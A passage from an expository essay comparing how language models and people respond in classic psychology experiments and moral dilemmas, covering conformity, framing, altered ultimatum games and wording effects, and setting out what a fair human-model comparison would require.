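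However, the prompt called the test the Asch *conformity* experiment, and that name may have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose acknowledges this and says that giving an experiment the wrong name would help settle the question, but he has not yet tried it.

When Bose named the experiment and also told the larger Llama model that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, the model conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8 per cent with the invented symbols. The first figure is close to the rate for people, but the much lower second figure suggests that the model was mostly repeating material about the line experiment from its training data.

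gpt-oss-120B showed different patterns in other experiments. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model showed no measurable tendency to do this, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. People also prefer a sure outcome more when the options are described as gains than as losses. The model showed almost none of this effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then showed slightly more of it than people do. A single score for a model's suggestibility would therefore hide these differences.

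Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for copying in another way, by changing a familiar game so that the well-known behaviour no longer earns the most points. In the altered ultimatum game, rejecting an offer earned 40 points instead of nothing, so a player trying to maximise points should have rejected any offer below 40. Of twelve open-weight models, only the one trained to reason used that cutoff. Another used the cutoff people usually use in the normal game, which looks like copying. Three had no cutoff at all, so memorisation does not explain every failure.

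Bin Tareaf compared the models with published human results for the normal game. We would also need people to play the altered game to know how badly the models did in it.

### What a fair comparison would need

The studies so far have different weaknesses, and together they show what a fair comparison of people and models would require:

- **The same manipulation.** People in the shopping mall smelled baking, while the models read about smells. The people in the comparison should read the same texts.
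- **The same outcome.** Picking up a stranger's books takes effort, but choosing option A costs a model nothing. Both groups could answer the same questions, or both could carry out a task with real consequences.
- **The same scale for the size of the effect.** Correlations would do, as they did for comparing traits with situations.
- **Repeated trials.** Each person and each model should face several situations more than once, so that researchers can check whether individuals keep their order.
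- **Unfamiliar scenarios.** The researchers should write new ones, and run versions that change irrelevant details.

We can put the distraction study on the same scale as the human experiments by treating its averages as shares of answers and applying the formula used earlier for Milgram's conditions. Llama's drop from no text to unpleasant text then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, almost as large as the effect of hurry on the seminary students. But the difference between neutral and unpleasant texts, which isolates the effect of emotion, corresponds to only 0.10. For GPT-4.1, even the difference between no text and unpleasant text corresponds to 0.06.

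Irrelevant details can affect a model's behavior more than the manipulation being tested. Bin Tareaf found that listing two possible actions in the opposite order changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. However, cosmetic changes had an effect in only 8 of the 71 comparisons he could make.

Two studies come closer to a fair comparison by giving people and models the same questions. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), people and models rated the morality of 30 acts, each in its original wording and in a version that looked similar but meant something different. People gave an average rating of −2.94 to cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him", and 0.48 to cutting it off "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly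 as closing it on an elderly neighbour. The model was too stable in these cases, since its ratings barely changed when the facts that justified them did, yet a test that only counts how often answers change would have scored it above people.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested changes that should make no difference to a moral decision. They put 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. In a second study with 490 people, most of the models tended to answer "no", so their decision about the same physical action changed with the wording of the question. People and GPT-4o showed no such tendency. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral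 advice*, both biases persisted in models when the dilemmas were more natural, while people showed neither.

This is the best direct evidence that an irrelevant change can affect models' moral choices more than people's. The manipulation and outcome were the same for both, and the results are on a common scale. But the people answered for themselves, whereas the models had to imitate or advise somebody. Changing "yes" to "no" also alters the wording of the question rather than applying a pressure such as hurry or an insistent experimenter.

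Neither study reports whether individuals keep their rank order from one situation to another. To find out, several hundred people and a few dozen current models could read Shaw and colleagues' texts before answering newly written dilemmas, then do the same with different dilemmas a month later. The averages would show whether the texts changed people's or models' answers more, and the correlations would show whether the most principled people and models were the same ones each time.
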